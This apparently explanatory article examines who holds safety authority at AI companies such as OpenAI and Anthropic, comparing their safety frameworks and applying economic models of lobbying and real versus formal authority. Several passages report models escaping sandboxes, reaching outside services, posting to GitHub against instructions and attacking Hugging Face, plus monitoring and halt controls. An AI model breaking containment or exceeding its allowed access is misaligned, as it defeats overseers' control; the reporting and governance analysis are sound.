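# Internal politics and resistance to moving safety authority in AI companies

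## What is safety authority in an AI company?

Safety authority is the power to set safety limits for an AI model, judge whether the model meets them, and stop or change its training, internal use or release. At the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no single person or group holds all of it. Researchers, safety staff, product managers, lawyers, executives and directors each have some, and sometimes part of it moves from one group to another. The group that loses it often objects. It may want to keep its influence, or it may have good reason to think the new holder will make worse decisions. Outsiders have trouble telling which.

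AI models are large programs that learn from data and from practice on tasks. Training that makes a model useful can also make it dangerous. For example, a model that is good at repairing software tends to be good at breaking into it, and its developers can only find out how good by testing it. Large developers have therefore published safety frameworks, which are rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the research nonprofit METR, lists what these frameworks share, including conditions for halting development, the timing of tests, oversight inside and outside the company, and a procedure for updating the rules. Someone has to act on each of these, and much of the internal politics is about who that should be.

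### The separate decisions

Safety authority breaks down into at least eight decision rights. A decision right is a recognised entitlement to make a particular decision.

- Setting limits: which capabilities or behaviours count as too dangerous, which safeguards each level of danger calls for, and when to amend either.
- Choosing tests: what to test for, on which version of the model, and with how much time and effort.
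- Judging results: whether the evidence shows that the model has crossed a limit, and whether the safeguards are good enough.
- Approving internal use: whether the company's own staff may put the model to work.
- Approving release: whether customers or the public get it, and with which restrictions.
- Stopping training: whether to pause or abandon a model that is still learning.
- Allocating compute and staff: who gets the computing power and the people that all the other decisions depend on.
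- Speaking to outsiders: what regulators, independent testers and the public learn, and when.

Several people can share a single kind of safety authority. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, safety advisers, several department heads and the executives may all propose changes to the rules, while the legal department runs the process and decides which updates are necessary.

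The right to judge test results is probably the part of safety authority that has grown most in importance lately. When a test gives a plain pass or fail, whoever reads the score has little discretion, but fewer such tests are still useful. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skills, only to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it had reached the ceiling of many objectively scored tests. The remaining evidence was noisy performance trends and the impressions of staff who had used the model. Competent people can disagree about such evidence, so it matters a good deal who decides.

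### One model, from training to release

Suppose that a company builds a model called Larch. The company is invented, but the division of labour resembles what large developers describe.

The head of research proposes the training run, and the chief executive grants the computing power, which every other team also wants. The safety team reads the plan and warns that Larch will probably be good at finding security holes, but at this stage the team can do little more than advise. The limits Larch will have to meet are already set out in a framework that the chief executive approved and the board reviewed the year before.

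Once training starts, the researchers save a copy of the partly trained model every week, and the safety team tests it if the team has enough chips that week. In the fifth week, the copy breaks out of its test environment. The safety engineer on duty is allowed to pause the run overnight while she finds out what happened. But a month-long halt would be very expensive, because it would leave chips idle and delay the model, so the head of research takes that decision to the chief executive.

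OpenAI gives some staff this kind of short-term power. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an alarm that pages OpenAI's safety, security and research teams when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff who have the right to stop a run may still not stop it quickly. In September 2026 an OpenAI model in training reached an outside service through a gap in the network controls. Monitors detected this after about 15 minutes and a human reviewer began work three minutes later, yet the run went on for about two and a half hours, according to *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a report by the Romanian news outlet Mediafax. By November OpenAI had a central control that could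 halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

At the invented company, Larch can now write good code, and the researchers want to use it. No written rule covers this, so the head of research decides. The safety team asks for two weeks of tests first and gets four days, which delays internal use, but the team had no power to prevent it.

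The product managers have already promised Larch to customers for June. The safety team writes up its results. A committee from safety, research, product and legal reviews them and recommends release with extra filters on hacking requests. The lawyers check what the company must report to regulators, and the chief executive approves the release. A board committee receives a briefing and could object, but it does not vote. The framework requires a safety report before any model is released, so the safety team could have delayed the launch by refusing to finish one. Because customers have been promised a date, the threat of delay gives the team some bargaining power. To block the launch outright, the team would have needed a written veto or the chief executive's support. OpenAI's arrangement is similar. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, management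 approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

On release day the company publishes a report on Larch. Safety researchers drafted it, lawyers and press officers edited it, and the chief executive made the final decision on whether to mention the breakout in week five.

### Who decides on paper and who decides in fact

Formal authority is the right to decide under the rules. Real authority is effective control over what the company decides, and whoever has the information often holds it. Economists have modeled the difference between the two. Larch's chief executive had formal authority over the release. But if he could not interpret the test results himself and had always followed the safety team's recommendation, the safety team had most of the real authority, even without a veto.

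A safety team can also have formal authority that is nearly worthless in practice. A team that has a written veto but sees the finished model only three days before launch will rarely know enough to use the veto with confidence. The people who draft the analysis also have an advantage. At Anthropic, subject experts write up their findings about a model and colleagues comment before the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the safety framework, makes the final decision. An officer in that position can overrule the experts but relies mostly on their account of the model.

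### How authority moves

A reallocation of safety authority is a change in who holds a decision right, or in the staff, budget or reporting line needed to use it.

Safety authority moves most visibly when a company changes its rules. In April 2026 Anthropic amended its framework so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and elects some of its directors, must approve the company's choice of outside reviewers. Management used to make that choice alone. The amendment is public. Because such changes are frequent, the power to amend the rules is a large part of the power to set limits. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February and July of that year.

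Authority also moves when the reporting line changes. Suppose Larch's head of safety used to report to the chief executive and now reports to the head of research. Her written duties under the framework are unchanged, but her budget, bonus and next promotion now depend on the person whose model she may have to delay.

A company can also weaken safety authority without repealing a rule, by cutting the resources needed to carry it out. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use when they run. A company that keeps the duty to monitor but provides only half the computing power needed will end up monitoring fewer models or using cruder tools.

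Outsiders are least likely to notice this last kind of change. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) proposed that developers publish how they divide internal computing between the models that staff use for sensitive work and other models. They acknowledged that these figures could reveal research strategy to competitors, and suggested giving the public summaries and regulators the details. Their table of proposed disclosures does not include the safety team's share of computing.

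### Why internal use matters as much as release

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) defined internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. This may be a stage before release or, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out, last for the model's whole life. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI treated practical work by employees as a separate stage between research in sealed environments and availability to outsiders, with a safety review before a model advances.

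Approving a model for internal use carries its own risks, even though only employees will use it, because they connect it to systems that customers never touch. At OpenAI these include the company's code, Slack messages and internal infrastructure. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that Claude had written more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026. A model with this access can damage the company's systems and introduce flaws into later models.

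The decision also comes early, when less is known about the model. Stix and colleagues noted that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. Beforehand, it held a 24-hour alignment review (a check for behaviour its developers did not intend), its first before internal use of a model. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledged that the most worrying behaviour appeared only after this review, while staff were using the model under monitoring.

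Internal use of a model can also have effects outside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that was instructed to post its results only to Slack. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on the public site GitHub. After this and other incidents, OpenAI withdrew the model from its staff, built new tests and monitors, and restored limited access. OpenAI also reports that limited, monitored use exposed failures that its earlier tests had missed. A safety team that refused all internal use would lose that information. The practical argument is therefore mostly about how many people get the model, what they may connect it to and who can withdraw it.

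Withdrawing an internal model can slow the work of colleagues who use it. An OpenAI employee who writes as Roon remarked, with approval, that the company had pulled "a well loved system" at the expense of "internal acceleration". Customers can complain about an unsafe product and journalists can test it, but the people best placed to object to a risky internal model are often the ones whose work it speeds up. Stix and colleagues argued that companies have weaker incentives to make a model safe for their own staff than for customers, and proposed a separate board with the final word on internal use. In most companies, such a board would take that decision away from someone in research or management.

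Outside pressure does little to make up for this. Kwon and Casper wrote in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that companies face public scrutiny after a release but no external accountability for internal use. California requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months. But Transformer explained that developers file these reports privately, and that the law sets no minimum standard for the safety practices they describe.

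### What the evidence can show

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that outsiders know far less about how companies approve internal use than about how they approve releases. Outsiders also know far less about most of what happens between teams, and each kind of source is biased in its own way.

Company documents are the best evidence of formal authority but poor evidence of real authority. A framework can establish that executives may reject the safety advisers' recommendation, but it doesn't show how often they have. Companies also choose when to disclose incidents. OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened, by Transformer's estimate. Embarrassing admissions, such as that a run continued for hours after an alarm, deserve more trust than reassurances. Outsiders can sometimes check one document against another. The forum post *Anthropic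 did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* compared two Anthropic publications and alleged that partners had the model well before the company published the risk discussion its own rules required. The allegation is an inference from dates and wording. Press coverage that rests on the same company announcement, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) largely does, adds less confirmation than it seems to.

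Leaks reveal information that companies would rather not publish, but they tend to overrepresent discontented staff, because contented staff seldom contact reporters. In November 2026 the news site Axios used more than two dozen sources for a report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether their strongest models could be released safely. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* recounts that some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Some feared that executives would put profit before safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that Axios did not name these employees or include any executive's response to that charge.

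Former employees can speak under their own names and know how decisions were made. But their knowledge soon goes out of date, and they often left because of a disagreement. Some also have a new position to advance. Transformer quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, on the dangers of internal models. He co-founded a nonprofit that develops standards for controlling AI, which gives him both expertise and a stake in the answer.

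Court testimony is some of the most detailed evidence available, because witnesses speak under oath and the other side can confront them with their old emails. But it covers only disputes that led to lawsuits. Lawyers choose their questions to win the case, and executives who testify are defending their own decisions.

Interviews depend on who grants access. In 2023, a reporter for Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* sat in on a meeting of Anthropic's alignment team and heard a co-founder argue with a researcher about an experiment. OpenAI, which Anthropic's founders had left, declined to comment.

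## Who may stop a model under the companies' own rules?

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they designate decides whether to release a model. The board can reverse that decision, while the company's safety advisers can only make recommendations. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decides, but in one kind of case the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. Both companies have rewritten their rules several times, and the largest rewrites replaced fixed limits with somebody's judgement.

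| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025; *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | *Responsible Scaling Policy*, versions 3.0 to 3.4, February to July 2026 |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Subject experts, after comments from colleagues |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designee | Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who else can stop it | Board | Board and Trust, if the decision rests partly on what competitors' models already make possible |
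| Who learns of it | A board committee, which can demand reports; the public, for major releases | The public, through Risk Reports with some redactions |
| Internal use | Covered for some models and some risks | Risk Reports explain decisions to continue development as well as to deploy |

### OpenAI's chain of decisions

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a decision on a new model goes through six steps.

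1. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The SAG determines whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper tests first. A model with High capability makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier. A Critical one opens a new route with no ready precedent.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could come about, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains.
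4. The SAG recommends release, requests more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or narrower conditions.
5. The chief executive or the designee accepts the remaining risk or refuses it.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision, and the board can reverse it or order a different course.

OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs hundreds of billions of dollars.

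The SAG has little formal power. Management appoints its members and its chair for one-year terms, and the chair makes any final decision the group needs. Management can also decide without the group, which under the framework "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The SAG could therefore delay a launch by asking for another study only as long as the chief executive was willing to wait.

But the group does have some power over which questions reach the chief executive. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to disaster, and it makes the final decision on whether the framework applies in doubtful cases. That decision determines whether most of the other steps happen. On 14 April 2025, the day before the current framework came out, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI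 Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* contrasted this with Deep Research, a web-searching tool that OpenAI did call a frontier model, in a report published weeks after the tool's release.

Employees may also request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, apart from highly sensitive details, so an executive who overrules the group must expect colleagues to find out. The public cannot request this summary. OpenAI commits to publishing its reasoning for major releases but not the SAG's recommendation, so outsiders cannot count how often management has rejected one.

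The board mostly reviews decisions that management has already made. The SSC has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports, but the framework doesn't require management to notify it before a release. If the committee learns of a launch afterwards, it can still order changes, but customers will already have the model.

### Which internal uses the rules reach

OpenAI's framework applies to AI agents that only employees use if the agents substantially extend what any existing system can do. The required safeguards depend on the type of danger. A model with High hacking ability needs protection against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. For High biological capability, safeguards against misuse are required only before outsiders get access. For High capability at speeding up AI research, the framework's table requires only security controls, such as protection against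 theft.

This gap is odd because accelerating research is exactly why a company would want an internal model. If a new model were an excellent research assistant but a mediocre hacker, the company could give it to every researcher without first showing that it had safeguards against the model acting on its own. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in 2025 that hacking was the only category to trigger such safeguards. The post still called the framework's attention to internal use a large improvement on the previous version, which had a single sentence on alignment.

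OpenAI has since described more checks on internal use than the framework contains. In its November 2026 account of the safety reviews between stages, OpenAI adds that the resulting determinations "may" go to the SAG, which leaves someone to decide when they do.

### How OpenAI's limits became judgements

In October 2023, OpenAI needed approval from a joint safety board with Microsoft to deploy models above a certain level of capability, according to *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents. That December, OpenAI adopted its first *Preparedness Framework*. The framework set up the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and a dedicated Preparedness team, and limited development and release based on a model's risk level, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*.

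The April 2025 version changed how OpenAI establishes that a model is safe enough. Previously, staff reran the capability tests on the model with its safeguards switched on. OpenAI now calls that approach flawed, and there is a good argument for that view. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests will score low on such a test, but a user who gets round the refusals can still use its full capability. Staff now assess each safeguard separately, and the SAG judges whether the safeguards together "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented this as a stronger requirement with clearer operational guidance.

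The same forum post objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how certain the company has to be, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Both descriptions are partly right, because the new method addresses a better question but has no published threshold for passing.

OpenAI also narrowed what it tests for. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and required remedies across society, and that its usage rules already covered political manipulation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He said OpenAI had earlier promised to test versions of a model trained further in a dangerous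 field such as bioengineering. The new framework mentions such training only as an example of what to do when OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify it.

A year later, OpenAI brought manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy Californian and European law. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation there as one of four risk categories, but calls its approach exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. The framework also has a much lower threshold for harm, covering risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. The directors of an Irish subsidiary oversee these risks for European purposes. Lawmakers therefore now hold some of the power to set limits, but decisions on individual models still go through the company's own chain of command.

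### The first Critical model

In 2025 OpenAI made two written statements that Astra tested: it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability, and it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards for that level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. Eleven days later it disclosed a two-week pause in some training and promised to revise the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI insisted that the new measures were not simply a reaction to its models' attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI restarted its largest paused run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated Astra Critical and judged the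 safeguards good enough for release.

Whether this sequence complied with the rules depends on how strictly one reads them. Smaller-scale training continued while OpenAI was still strengthening its safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with a halt. But OpenAI had not yet confirmed the Critical rating, and it confined the remaining work to more secure systems. OpenAI still had no revised framework in place when the rating came. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. The company was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

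The decision to release Astra was also discretionary. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor. In tests that tempted the models to attack the surrounding security systems, the predecessor tried in 56% of cases and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but OpenAI's announcement did not give the refusal rate Astra had to reach, so readers can't tell whether 85% would also have been enough.

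The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) observed that OpenAI did not disclose who decided to slow Astra. The article relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies. Under the published rules, the SAG recommended and management decided, so the article was wrong to claim that the team had previously "owned that call". The team may have had considerable real authority through its analysis, but a reorganisation could remove that authority without any change to the text of the framework.

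### Anthropic's chain of decisions

Anthropic gives more of the decision to one designated official, the Responsible Scaling Officer. After the officer hears from experts and decides, the company must explain its reasoning in a Risk Report. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the February 2026 rewrite, these reports assess both overall and marginal risk and give the reasons for continuing development and deployment.

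Marginal risk is the danger that a model adds to what already exists. If a competitor has released a model that can help a novice make a known pathogen, a second model with the same ability may add little marginal risk, even though the overall risk is high. Anthropic's board and the Trust must approve any decision to go ahead that rests partly on this kind of argument. The extra check makes sense because a company under commercial pressure will find it attractive to argue that its competitors are doing the same thing anyway.

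OpenAI's framework allows a similar argument, with different checks. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, as long as this does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the competitor, which would be easy if the competitor had almost no safeguards. The framework does not specifically require board approval for the change.

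Anthropic's rewrite moved authority from the written rule to the people who apply it. Earlier versions centred on AI Safety Levels, a series of capability levels with safeguards for each. Version 3.0 moves the notes on these levels to an appendix and opens the main text with recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI explained that Anthropic can now report that it considers the risk from the industry unacceptably high and still decide to proceed. Anthropic hopes that this openness will improve public awareness. The company has long argued that its kind of risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". There were four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, and five more in 2026.

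Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) had criticized such flexibility before the rewrite. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they warned that companies that measure risk relative to one another could all weaken their standards over time. They also found that some revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification, which leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a company had learned something or was backing away from its commitments.

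### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%; the median was 18%.

The median score was 20% on the governance criteria, which cover decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. A hypothetical company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 75%, a wider gap than in any other part of the study. Low governance scores are harder to excuse if, as Stelling and colleagues suggested, companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risk may still need to be invented.

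Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive dedicated to risk. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail, and the other eight, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and left unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

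These scores describe documents as they stood in 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced the version that ranked first. Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that the scores measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company may also do more or less than it has written down. OpenAI, for example, scored zero on having a risk officer but still slowed Astra. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index goes beyond the documents, with 33 indicators of company practice in six areas, but it gives less detail on the frameworks themselves.

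The law may make the documents even less informative. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. A lawyer now has a reason to suggest changing "we will pause" in a draft to "we may consider pausing", even if the company's intentions have not changed.

Staff do not always know the rules. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" inside the company, and that it was never clear what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise or whose job it was.

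## Why would a team resist giving up authority over safety?

A team with authority over safety gets staff, computing power and a say in later decisions, so it has selfish reasons as well as sound ones to keep that authority. Economists have studied both kinds of reason since the 1980s, mostly with manufacturers and conglomerates in mind. They didn't design their models for AI companies, so applying them there involves some guesswork.

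### Why staff spend time on lobbying

Influence activity is time and effort people spend trying to sway a decision inside their organisation instead of doing productive work. In 1988 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts explained why sensible, self-interested people do so much of it. The people who have the information needed for a decision usually also have a personal stake in the outcome, which gives them a reason to slant what they find out and pass on. At an AI company, the researchers who trained a model know a lot about how it behaves, but a finding that it is dangerous would delay their own project. A safety team that keeps reporting no danger may struggle to justify next year's budget.

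Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Bargaining, influence costs, and organization*, argued that lobbying harms an organization even when its leader is honest and intelligent. Staff lose working time, and the leader makes worse decisions because some of the information is slanted or missing. Measures against lobbying also have drawbacks, since a manager who excludes interested teams from discussions loses their knowledge.

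A leader can't prevent lobbying by promising to ignore it. Suppose a chief executive announces in January that the safety team's decisions on internal use will be final. In June, the head of research brings new test results suggesting that one of those decisions was wrong. If the results are sound, the chief executive ought to listen. Everyone can foresee this in January, so the head of research starts building a case straight away.

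Limiting managers' discretion can save effort that teams would otherwise spend lobbying them. If a written rule bars staff from using a model until it has passed a fixed set of tests, teams have less to lobby about. The rule will sometimes lead to the wrong decision, so this approach makes most sense for decisions that matter a lot to the teams and little to the company, such as which of two competent teams runs a routine test. When the decision is whether to release a dangerous model, a bad rule could do far more harm than the lobbying it prevents.

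In their 1988 essay, Milgrom and Roberts recommended that companies trying to reduce lobbying first restrict who takes part in decisions and change the criteria for making them, and use financial incentives only as a last resort. Restricting who takes part is riskier at an AI company, because the excluded team may be the one that has noticed something dangerous.

Milgrom and Roberts also thought that people would fight less over a rule if they agreed on it long before anyone could tell whom it would favour. But this works only if the rule is hard to change afterwards. Safety frameworks are easy to change, as Anthropic's frequent revisions show, so a team that loses an argument over one version can start lobbying over the next.

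Putting one person in charge of everything can increase lobbying within a company. Powell (2012), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Firm Boundaries and Organizational Practices*, models two managers and two decisions. Each manager cares about both decisions but lobbies only over those the other controls. If both care equally and the cost of lobbying rises with the square of the effort, giving both decisions to one manager stops that manager's lobbying but doubles the other's effort. The second manager's lobbying costs quadruple, so the total is twice what it would be if each manager controlled one decision. A company that gives every safety decision to the head of research should therefore expect much more lobbying from the head of safety, and vice versa.

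The decision maker in Powell's model expects slanted evidence and corrects for it, but a manager who stopped lobbying would be at a disadvantage. If a chief executive assumes that the safety team exaggerates every warning, an accurate warning will count for too little. The model is too optimistic, since it assumes that the decision maker knows how much to correct. Milgrom and Roberts pointed out that complex information may be impossible to unscramble, and leaders then have to act on reports they know to be incomplete or inaccurate. This is closer to the situation of an AI company whose remaining evidence consists largely of staff impressions. Powell also assumes that the managers have to keep working together, at least in the short run, whereas many AI researchers could leave within weeks.

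### An illustrative fight over one decision right

The cost of such a fight is easy to work out in a simple case, with invented figures. Suppose that the research and safety teams at Larch's developer both want the right to approve internal use. The right is worth 100 staff-weeks to each team, and each team's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If research spends x weeks and safety spends y, research can expect a net gain of

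100x/(x + y) − x

Research should keep adding effort until one more week of lobbying raises the expected prize by exactly one week. Setting the derivative of the net gain to zero gives

100y/(x + y)² = 1

The safety team faces the same condition with x and y swapped. Both conditions hold only if x equals y, which reduces each to 100/(4x) = 1, so x = 25. Each team spends 25 weeks and has an even chance of winning. Together they spend 50 weeks, half of what the right is worth.

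Neither team can do better by changing only its own effort. If the safety team spends 25 weeks, the research team can expect a net gain of 25 weeks if it also spends 25, but only about 23 if it spends 16 or 36. A coin toss would have given each team the same even chance of winning and an expected gain of 50 weeks.

The outcome also depends on how much each team values the right. If research values it at 100 weeks of work and safety at 50, research spends about 22 weeks, safety spends about 11, and research wins two times out of three. Which team is better at judging models doesn't affect this result. More contenders increase the waste. Four teams that each value the right at 100 weeks would spend about 19 weeks each, or 75 in total.

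This kind of contest is a form of rent-seeking. Economists developed the theory of rent-seeking mainly to study companies that compete for government favours, but Milgrom and Roberts argued that such competition wastes resources under any central authority, public or private.

The calculation is too harsh on lobbying because it assumes that lobbying only improves a team's chance of winning. If the safety team spends ten of its weeks on new tests and finds a real flaw, the company benefits. The calculation also leaves out the effects on everyone outside the two teams. Losing fifty weeks would be worthwhile if the contest gave the decision to a team that prevented a disaster, but the contest could just as easily give it to the wrong team.

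### Teams that expect cuts

Teams fight harder when they expect to shrink. Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts (1992), in *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes*, concluded that the prospect of decline and layoffs raises influence costs in companies with several units. Staff in a struggling division want to protect their jobs, and the division can try to get money from healthier ones. In a company with a single focus, these extra costs are smaller or absent. This helps explain why companies sell poorly performing units. After the sale, the unit's managers have no claim on the former parent's money, so they gain nothing by lobbying its executives.

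A safety team that loses a decision right may reasonably fear that it will lose staff next, so it may resist a small transfer as fiercely as a proposal to close the team. Meyer and her co-authors attribute the extra lobbying to the threat of layoffs. If they are right, a credible promise to protect jobs and budget could reduce resistance more than further argument about the merits of the transfer.

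Selling the safety team is much less practical for an AI company, because the team earns no revenue and mostly offers knowledge of that company's own models. The company could give the work to outside testers, but they would depend on the company for access and future contracts, so they would have their own reasons to lobby.

The prospects of the whole company also matter, but their effect runs in the opposite direction. *Influence Costs, Structural Inertia, and Organizational Change* (Schaefer, 1998) found that changing an organisation involves higher influence costs when the firm's prospects are good, presumably because there is more to fight over. The model would explain the common belief that firms often change only after a crisis threatens their survival. The leading AI companies have grown very fast, so by this reasoning their teams should resist change strongly. OpenAI promised to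 revise its framework soon after the Hugging Face attack, but this is weak evidence for the theory at best, because the attack hardly threatened the company's survival.

### When a board has to rely on management

The distinction between formal and real authority comes from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997). In its model, a principal has the right to decide, and an agent investigates and advises. Both can put effort into studying the options, and each ends up knowing either everything or nothing about them. If the principal knows the facts, she chooses what she prefers. If only the agent knows them, the principal follows the agent's recommendation, because choosing without information could be disastrous. If neither knows, they do nothing.

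As an illustration, take a board committee with the final say over a model. The committee learns the facts for itself with a probability of 0.1, and management knows them with a probability of 0.9. Management's recommendation prevails when the committee doesn't know the facts and management does, which happens with probability

(1 − 0.1) × 0.9 = 0.81

Management therefore has real authority in 81% of cases, although the committee could overrule it every time. If the committee hires its own experts and raises its probability to 0.5, management's share falls to 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, even though the rules haven't changed. An executive who values influence would have reason to oppose hiring the experts even if they didn't object to the committee's formal powers.

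The 45% depends on management being as diligent as before. In Aghion and Tirole's model, management would be less diligent, because learning the facts helps it only when the committee doesn't know them. Management studies the question until the extra effort needed to become slightly more certain equals (1 − E)b, where E is the committee's probability of knowing the facts and b is what management gains from getting its way. Suppose that this extra effort rises in proportion to management's own probability of knowing, and that management's probability is 0.9 when the committee's is 0.1. Management's probability is then 1 − E, so it drops to 0.5 when the committee's reaches 0.5.

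| Committee's probability of knowing | Management's probability of knowing | Committee decides for itself | Management's recommendation prevails | Nobody knows enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 (diligence unchanged) | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 (diligence falls) | 50% | 25% | 25% |

In the last row, somebody knows the facts in only 75% of cases, down from 91%. The committee still gains from the extra control, leaving aside the cost of the experts, if management's favourite option is worth, on average, less than about 71% as much to the committee as its own favourite. If the two sides agree more closely than that, the committee loses more from management's lower effort than it gains from control. So an executive who warns that close supervision will discourage careful preparation could be correct, even if they are also trying to protect their own authority.

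Taking away a team's authority can also make it share less information. A subordinate who shares early findings leaves the superior better informed, and so risks losing control of the decision. Aghion and Tirole found that an agent with the right to decide shares more than a subordinate does when the two sides want very different things, though subordination may encourage sharing when they want similar things. A product team that loses its say over release might therefore tell the safety team less about how customers use the model.

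A subordinate has more real authority when their superior is overloaded or short of time. An overloaded superior investigates each decision less, and a rushed one is more likely to rubber-stamp the subordinate's proposal.

The economic model fits AI companies badly in several respects. Knowledge about an AI system is rarely all or nothing, and a committee and its executives may share the same mistaken belief. The model also includes only the benefits to the principal and the agent, not harm to anyone else. Perhaps most important, Aghion and Tirole assume that nothing happens when neither side knows enough, but a product with a launch date may go out unless someone objects. Management would then also get its way in the 9% of cases in which neither side knows the facts, bringing its total to 90%.

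### Power that comes from being needed

Some people have power because an organisation would suffer if they left. *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms* (Rajan and Zingales, 2001) gives the example of the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi. Large investors disliked the agency's direction and tried to cut the pay of its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left and took many senior executives and some important clients with him. The investors had the legal rights of owners, but much of what made the agency valuable could leave with its chairman.

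Rajan and Zingales set out the underlying theory in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998). They traced power to critical resources that a firm needs and can't easily replace, including ideas and skilled people. A firm can give employees power by giving them access to such a resource. Access can motivate people better than ownership, because it is valuable only to those who learn to use the resource well.

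In an AI company, the critical resources include chips, models and the few people who know how to train them. Suppose a safety team has spent two years building tools to inspect the inner workings of its company's models. If it loses access to new models, most of that work loses its value. The team would have good reason to fight the change even if its budget, job titles and formal duties stayed the same.

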